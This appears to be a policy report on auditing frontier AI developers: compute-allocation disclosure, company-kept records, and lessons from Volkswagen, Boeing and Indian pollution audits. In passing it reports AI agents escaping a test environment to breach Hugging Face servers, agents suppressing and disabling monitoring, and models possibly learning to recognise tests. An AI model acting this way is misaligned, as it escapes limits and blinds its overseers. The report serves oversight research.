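An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can start a training job without an engineer's involvement. An auditor could use the links to trace that job to the agent, and then to the person who gave it the task.

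Next, the company converts the hours of different chips to one unit, such as the "H100-equivalent", based on Nvidia's H100. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose Company D uses 60,000 H100s to serve customers and 16,000 newer chips for research. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research gets 40,000 of 100,000 units, or 40 per cent. If each counts as two, research gets 32,000 of 92,000, or about 35 per cent. A company could honestly use either ratio, since a new chip may improve on the H100 more for training than for answering requests.

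AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet in use. Idle chips don't run jobs, so the company can't calculate this figure from the job log alone. An auditor would also want the physical checks on total computing, to confirm that these chips were idle.

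The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion ratios, possible mistakes, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn so that larger projects are more likely to appear. If 10 per cent of the computing classed as non-capabilities work were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. At 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Readers would also have to recognise the research from the company's own description.

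Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They want companies to move it as soon as possible to a document that carries heavier liability for false figures, such as a company's financial disclosures.

Finally, the auditor checks the declared shares and, as Lifland adds, looks for undeclared work.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with one company that isn't slowing down and one that is:

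| Use of computing | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen label the 2 per cent "trained on". It covers requests that the company answered for customers and then used to improve its models, either by training on the exchanges directly or by paraphrasing them first. Dean and Larsen count this computing towards capabilities because it produced training data as well as serving customers. This brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one.

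### A smaller share of a larger total

A company can reduce the share of its computing that goes to research and still do more research than before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's computing that year, a smaller share than in 2024. Even if research had taken all of OpenAI's computing in 2024, half of the quadrupled total would be twice as much.

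A company that cut capabilities work from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing while quadrupling the total would still increase its capabilities computing, from 66 units to 80. It would be moving more slowly than it could have, but perhaps no more slowly than last year. A useful disclosure therefore has to give the total as well as the shares, and a company that claims to be "slowing" has to say what it is slower than.

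The shares also depend on whether a developer's total includes the computing other companies use to run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this computing counts as the developer's, partly because the developer may be unable to move it to research. Suppose Company D uses 64 of its 100 units for capabilities research, and its cloud partners use another 30 units of their own to run its models. If Company D adds those 30 to its total, its research share falls from 64 to 49 per cent, even though its research hasn't changed.

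Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that gives a rough idea of how much a cut would slow a company down. The model, by Ryan Greenblatt, treats progress in AI software as a product of research labour and research computing:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If total computing and research labour stay the same, cutting capabilities computing from 66 to 20 per cent of the total multiplies the speed of progress by (20/66)^0.45, or about 0.58. The company would cut this computing by more than two-thirds but lose only around two-fifths of its speed. The real slowdown could be larger, because AI agents do some of the research labour and running them also counts as capabilities computing.

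In the blog version of the VCAD proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable policy.

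### Classifying work by purpose

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Such work includes experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is a difficult case here, as it is in counting training compute. Suppose Company D trains Model M to notice when its summary of a patient's letter includes a diagnosis that wasn't in the letter. Dean and Larsen's rule counts this as capabilities work because it also makes Model M better at summarising. Under a cap, the project would therefore compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same computing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of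 Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that commits a fixed share of computing to safety before it knows how well the safety research will work, and found that the commitment did little harm unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

The computing used for customers' conversations is hard to classify at the time. When a clinic asks for a summary in March, Company D may not know whether it will ever train on the exchange. If it decides to do so in September, its March disclosure will have put that computing in the wrong category. Company D would need to correct the old report or count the computing in the new one, and an auditor would need to be able to trace the training data back to the original requests.

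A company's own use of its models can also serve two purposes at once. An engineer might ask Model M to write a test for dangerous behaviour and, in the same session, have it speed up the software that Company D uses for training. The log would link the session to any research jobs it launched, but it wouldn't show whether the engineer learned something from the safety test that improved the next model.

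Classification errors become more serious once a company slows down. In Dean and Larsen's example without a slowdown, other research takes only 4 per cent of the computing. If all of it were really capabilities work, the capabilities total would rise from 66 to 70 per cent, or by about a sixteenth. In the slowdown example, the same mistake would raise the total from 20 to 31 per cent, or by more than half.

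### Pressure to misreport

Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. A company could leave computing out of the log, do research on computing outside the reported total, or classify capabilities research as something else. They warn that the last two can happen without explicit deception. For example, staff working under a cap may settle every doubtful case in the company's favour.

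Executives could also lie, or a group of employees could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen recommend that the report explicitly state that the company isn't misclassifying research or running it on outside computing. They expect chief executives and boards would then check more carefully that they weren't signing something false.

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. The system is still only a proposal, so they base this estimate on reasoning about how well those measures would work, not on errors counted in real audits. They say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

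If the 6 per cent means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that declared 15 per cent for capabilities could be using 21 per cent. Under Greenblatt's model, its software would then improve about 16 per cent faster than the declared figure implied. Even 21 per cent would be a large reduction from 66 per cent. But if a company declared a cut from 66 to 62 per cent, the whole cut would fall within the margin of error. An audit this accurate could therefore confirm a drastic slowdown but not a modest one, and companies would probably agree to modest ones first.

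### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026, two months before the VCAD proposal, Anthropic published some figures on how it allocates its computing. They appear in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

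According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also work on safety. A single week may also be unrepresentative, for example if a large training run starts or ends.

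Both figures are shares of research computing, not of all the company's computing. Dean and Larsen's example without a slowdown gives a similar proportion, since 4 ÷ (64 + 4) is also about 6 per cent. But their category excludes safety work that improves capabilities, which a company might include in its own count of "safety work".

These two figures can't show whether Anthropic is slowing its capabilities research. If the company moved computing from customers to safety researchers, safety's share would rise while capabilities research continued at the same speed. In Gan's model, too, moving computing from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

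Outsiders can estimate the split between research and customer use from financial reports. Epoch AI estimates, using figures reported by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 and 40 per cent. Shares of spending can differ from shares of chip-hours, because companies pay different prices for different chips.

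The September figures were Anthropic's own. The company said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor metrics like these and have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was already examining the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, reviewed data on training compute and interviewed about 15 employees. But METR was investigating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, not auditing the 6 and 12 per cent figures.

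METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments, and that this extra computing then accounts for part of the gain. If this is right, limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's estimate suggests, and an audited figure for that computing would be more valuable.

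### Confidentiality, cost and definition

Developers can object that an audit would expose their secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material.

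VCAD could work similarly, with the auditor seeing the job log and the public seeing only a few percentages. Lifland considers even those percentages less necessary than the auditor's check. The descriptions of 30 projects would reveal more, but they would cover only work the company had classified as having little effect on capabilities. This arrangement seems a good answer to the worry about rivals, but outsiders would depend on an auditor whose evidence they can't see, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

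Customer confidentiality also limits what an auditor can check. If a clinic has opted out of data retention, an auditor could confirm how much computing the clinic used but not what it was used for.

Disclosure alone doesn't slow anything down. A company has to pay for the logging and the audit, but it can publish how it divides its computing and carry on as before. The larger drawbacks come from acting on the figures. IFP, a US think tank, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and scientific breakthroughs such as new cures. It would therefore move resources away from automated AI research only after that research had passed a risk threshold. Dean and Larsen's slowdown would also give customers 51 per cent of the computing instead of 19. In Gan's model, however, taking computing from capabilities research means that customers wait longer for better models.

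The objection about definitions is harder to answer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary of capabilities research isn't that important, as long as a company can't use computing outside the boundary to make large capability gains. But someone still has to judge which gains are large, often before the research produces results.

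Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block companies from using their newest models internally. One version is a deployment lag, under which a company could do AI research only with models that were, say, six months old. An auditor would then check which model a job used, which is easier than establishing whether the job improved capabilities. Lifland points out that the auditor would still have to account for all the company's computing, distinguish internal from external use and make sure nobody brought in research that a newer model had done elsewhere. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research computing as similarly good to deployment lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term.

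The standard of proof also depends on who has to be convinced. Cankaya's objection to relying on totals in agreements between rival states extends to the split between training and inference. For a company trying to reassure its own regulator, audited shares could be a reasonable start, especially if the regulator can fine it for reporting false ones.

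## What goes wrong when the company being judged keeps the records?

Company D benefits if Model M is certified, decides what its own software logs, and knows far more about the model than Body B does. Even honest employees have a reason to settle doubtful questions in the company's favour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said the policy's original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

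### Five kinds of failure

A company's records can mislead in at least five ways, and only fabrication requires someone to write down something false.

| Failure | Example at Company D | Could every entry be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves a month of earlier training out of the compute figure | Yes |
| Favourable classification | Calls the production of synthetic data "research", so that it doesn't count as training | Yes, if the definition is open to argument |
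| Selective reporting | Runs a test five times and reports the best result | Yes |
| Records that no longer match the product | Publishes August's test results for a model it retrained in September | Yes |
| Fabrication | Enters 13 per cent utilisation when the software measured 40 | No |

Selective reporting can make a failing model appear to pass. Suppose Model M would refuse 97.5 per cent of harmful requests in the long run, just below the 98 per cent that Body B requires. By luck, it would still refuse at least 980 out of 1,000 in about 18 per cent of tests. If Company D ran the test five times with new requests each time, its chance of passing at least once would be:

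1 − (1 − 0.18)^5 ≈ 0.63

Bans on false or misleading statements, such as the one in California's SB 53, work best against fabrication. A developer that left out a test or chose a convenient definition can argue that it acted in good faith.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States, and much of the evidence comes from the carmaker's own laboratory tests. Volkswagen installed software in some diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

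The laboratory instruments worked properly, but the results misled the EPA because they described the car in a state that customers never drove it in. Volkswagen also didn't disclose the software in its applications for certification.

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant only for certification tests. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add checks for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

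An AI service is harder to check in this way. Anyone can buy a diesel car and measure its exhaust on the road, and the researchers could test older Volkswagens as well as new ones. Company D runs Model M on its own servers, knows which account each request comes from, and can replace the model overnight. A regulator could copy the EPA's response by sending unannounced tests through an ordinary customer's account, but this would test only the current version.

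Intent is also harder to establish. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise tests, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it, as Fable 5.2 may have done. The developer could then submit misleading results in good faith.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated some of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. According to AirInsight, these "authorized representatives" could act for the FAA in checking that aircraft systems and designs met its requirements.

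The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds. Boeing withheld this result from the FAA and its customers, according to a House of Representatives committee's final report, quoted in Business Jet Traveler. The FAA's record therefore contained the four-second assumption but not the evidence against it. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the committee recommended creating one.

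Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee then investigated for 18 months. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also documented cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA, although in some of these cases a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing.

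Most AI developers face weaker controls than Boeing did. The FAA had to approve the aircraft before it could carry passengers, and could ground it afterwards. Boeing's representatives also had duties to the FAA, whereas the engineers who write Company D's logs answer only to Company D. Harm from AI can also be harder to notice and investigate than an airliner crash, after which investigators recover flight recorders from the wreckage. If Model M left a drug allergy out of a summary and a patient later became ill, nobody might suspect the model, and Company D would hold the only full record of what the model did.

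### Disputed AI records in 2025 and 2026

Several AI developers have published safety records that turned out to be incomplete or that outsiders seriously disputed. Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and for which Gallagher writes. Nobody has proved fabrication in any of the cases below.

OpenAI is accused of omitting risk tiers from its reports on new models. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in each of these four categories. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in its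 reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to the assessments it had published under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

An earlier dispute was about how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called its own policy's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that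 it had no definitive test for this ability. Even if OpenAI read the policy correctly, it ruled in its own favour using a measurement it knew to be weak.

Disputes can arise even when a company's limit is numerical. Elon Musk's company xAI had a policy against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing the policy, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

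Google used the word "experimental" in a similar way. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. According to the campaign group PauseAI, a Google executive explained the missing report by calling the model an "experimental" release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August of breaking its safety commitments.

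In February 2026 critics asked whether Google's records still matched its product. An updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but not proven.

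The best-known case of selective reporting is Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard score. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has been selective. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula found that it couldn't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's report on those models, partly because Anthropic had used internal testing systems.

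### A gap that Anthropic found itself

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its February risk report had missed a serious gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one software setting, meant only for internal use, turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

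Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used another Claude model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

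An outsider checking the February report against Anthropic's log of flagged requests would have found nothing wrong, because the same setting had stopped the log from recording them. Anthropic itself found and published its mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of Anthropic for revealing so much, provided it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

### The Hugging Face incident

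In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Public accounts differ on who noticed. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. Fifteen state attorneys general, relying on press reports, said in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Most of the logs that could settle the question belong to OpenAI, so the attorneys general told it to preserve 11 categories of material and warned of court sanctions if it didn't.

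OpenAI later published a technical report that reflected poorly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. The monitoring had worked, but the staff misjudged the alert.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its promises about safety were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hid the full extent of its violations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. *In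 transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had already disclosed those six incidents in September. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A developer whose agents can reach the logging system may hold false records even if no employee falsified them. Volkswagen and Boeing did not have this problem, because their cars and aircraft could not edit company files.

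### The case for letting developers keep the records

The best argument for letting a company keep its own records is that nobody else knows enough to keep them. An obscure setting in Anthropic's software turned off its filters, and a cloud company or regulator would probably not have known the setting existed. Singer and colleagues note that frontier developers have much of the relevant technical expertise. Outsiders could also write rules that require detailed records of last year's risks but don't cover newer ones.

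Developers also have secrets to protect. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. The company argued that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Copying detailed logs to an outside body would also give thieves a second place to steal customers' messages or clues to how a model works.

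A company that lies can face fines and lawsuits, and its internal messages may become evidence. In September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for information (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The argument from expertise is a convincing reason for the developer to write the records, but not for it to hold the only copy or be free to change them. Company D can write its own log and send Body B a daily hash, which reveals almost nothing about the contents. The argument from liability is weaker because liability deters fabrication, while most of the disputes above are about omissions and definitions. SB 53's fines are also tiny for OpenAI, which Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion.

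### Records held by other companies

Some facts about Model M also appear in the records of Company D's suppliers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large AI customers' computing, verify what those customers report, and in some cases cut off those that break the rules. The paper compares this to banks' duties to check customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering.

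| Record holder | What its records can show | What they can't show | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Number of chips, hours of use, and probably whether the work was training or inference | The training data, or whether a particular safety test took place | Keeping a large customer, which it may partly own |
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, and to whom | What the chips did | Selling more chips |
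| Electricity supplier | Total energy used at a site | Which model used it, or for what purpose | Keeping a large customer |

If Company D had rented the chips for the first Model M, the bill would confirm that it used 16,000 chips for 54 days. That limits the total to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout. The bill would not show whether average utilisation was 40 or 13 per cent, which determines whether the model was above the EU's threshold. The cloud company would need technical data from the chips to narrow the range. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use such data to estimate the computing used and recognise large training runs, but they warn that customers may try to disguise their work.

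The more serious problem is that a cloud company may not be independent of the AI developer. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, which works with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which work with Anthropic. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, no outside company supplies the computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, but that would leave the company checking itself.

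Chip makers can have similar ties. Campaigners have complained to California's attorney general that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, according to ArcaMax. Electricity suppliers have the least stake in any particular model, though some data centres generate their own power. These suppliers' records are still useful because Company D would have to persuade another company to falsify its accounts too. They are most useful for detecting computing that Company D left out or invented, and offer almost no help with selective reporting of test results.

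### Commitments published in advance

Publishing a plan before the results are known makes selective reporting and omissions easier to spot. Company D could announce that it will run the refusal test once, on a stated version, and publish the result whatever it is. If no result appeared, outsiders would know to ask for it. Critics noticed the missing risk tiers because OpenAI had said in May what it would report.

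A company can also rewrite its commitments when they become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy. According to Gallagher, the new version dropped the central promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures for transparency and accountability. A company can also promise less when its promises are legally binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much vaguer document to comply with it and kept its detailed promises in a policy that isn't legally binding. Advance commitments therefore work best for a single test or training run, where the company has little time to change them.

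### Whistleblowers and personal liability

Employees can report things that appear in no record. At least some of the concerns existed inside Boeing but never reached the FAA. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI also demanded that it not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's main protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant at Company D who noticed a missing month of training would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but not those who report dangers that break no law. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a damaging report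 could cost them money even if nobody retaliated. And employees can report only what they notice. Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for 11 months.

Personal liability gives executives a reason to ask questions before they sign a safety report. In a lawsuit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's office is seeking to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state. Such liability could deter an executive who sees company fines as a business cost.

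The Volkswagen and Boeing cases suggest that personal liability works better against deliberate deception than against omission. Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States, while a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged with deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX. Holding executives liable for what they knew can also encourage them not to find out. US financial reporting law addresses this by requiring chief executives to certify both that the accounts are accurate to their knowledge and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An AI law could similarly require Company D's chief executive to sign a description of how the company searched for missing logs and unreported tests.

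## How much can an outside auditor add?

An outside auditor can search for missing logs and unreported tests instead of taking the company's word that there are none. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in India.

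### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to hire outside auditors. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

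*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a new system on the 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system for two years. For the others, four things changed:

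1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

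Checking a fifth of the readings is enough to make regular cheating risky. If an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them was:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 0.89

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they presumably looked more natural. The new system cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

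Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

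The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor's reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks. And if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of fixed pay with a bribe.

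### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but the conflict of interest is the same. They point out that companies also choose and pay their own auditors under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 certification works the same way.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model. Random assignment would achieve little with so few to choose from, but a regulator could still assign the auditor and a central fund could pay it.

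Repeat checks also work less well for AI models. The engineering colleges could take their own sample from the same chimney, but a second auditor repeating Body B's tests on Model M would be sending requests to Company D's server again. If that server was running a different version from the one clinics use, the second auditor would get the same misleading result and appear to confirm it.

Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with and standard equipment for taking them, whereas even an honest AI auditor may not know what to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science isn't yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing". Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. According to Cotra, companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute about the risk of losing control of AI,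 and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies do publish results from behavioural tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

This objection is strong against auditing a claim such as "Model M is safe", but much weaker against auditing records. Body B can check whether Company D used 16,000 chips for 54 days without knowing what makes a model dangerous.

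The plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An AI audit with no consequences might produce truthful reports without changing behaviour.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an AI audit need to know how much of it depends on trusting the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The lowest level is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

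| Level | What the auditor examines | Trust in the company's evidence | Recommendation or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Heavy | Starting point for frontier AI generally; the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
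| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

For an AAL-1 audit, Body B could test Model M and largely accept Company D's description of how the service works. For AAL-2, it would also need internal documents and interviews, and would examine how the company protects its weights and decides whether a model is safe to release. AAL-4 would probably require much of the unfinished technology for verifying training and finding undeclared computing, because Body B would have to rule out that Company D had prepared a consistent set of false records.

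Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, for instance if someone steals it. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, Body B's finding about Model M might lapse on the day Company D replaced safety filter 2.3, months before the certificate expired.

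To protect auditors' independence, they recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on pay arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that stand to gain from more auditing. UL Solutions sells testing and certification, the AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI systems, and METR and Apollo Research evaluate models. Their interest is a reason to want evidence that the higher levels are worth what they cost, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong.

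### Reviewing whether a company follows its own rules

A compliance review is narrower than a full audit because it checks only whether a developer is following its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, lists six things the company has to decide: who does the review, what information they see, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect later decisions, and when the review happens. For each, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

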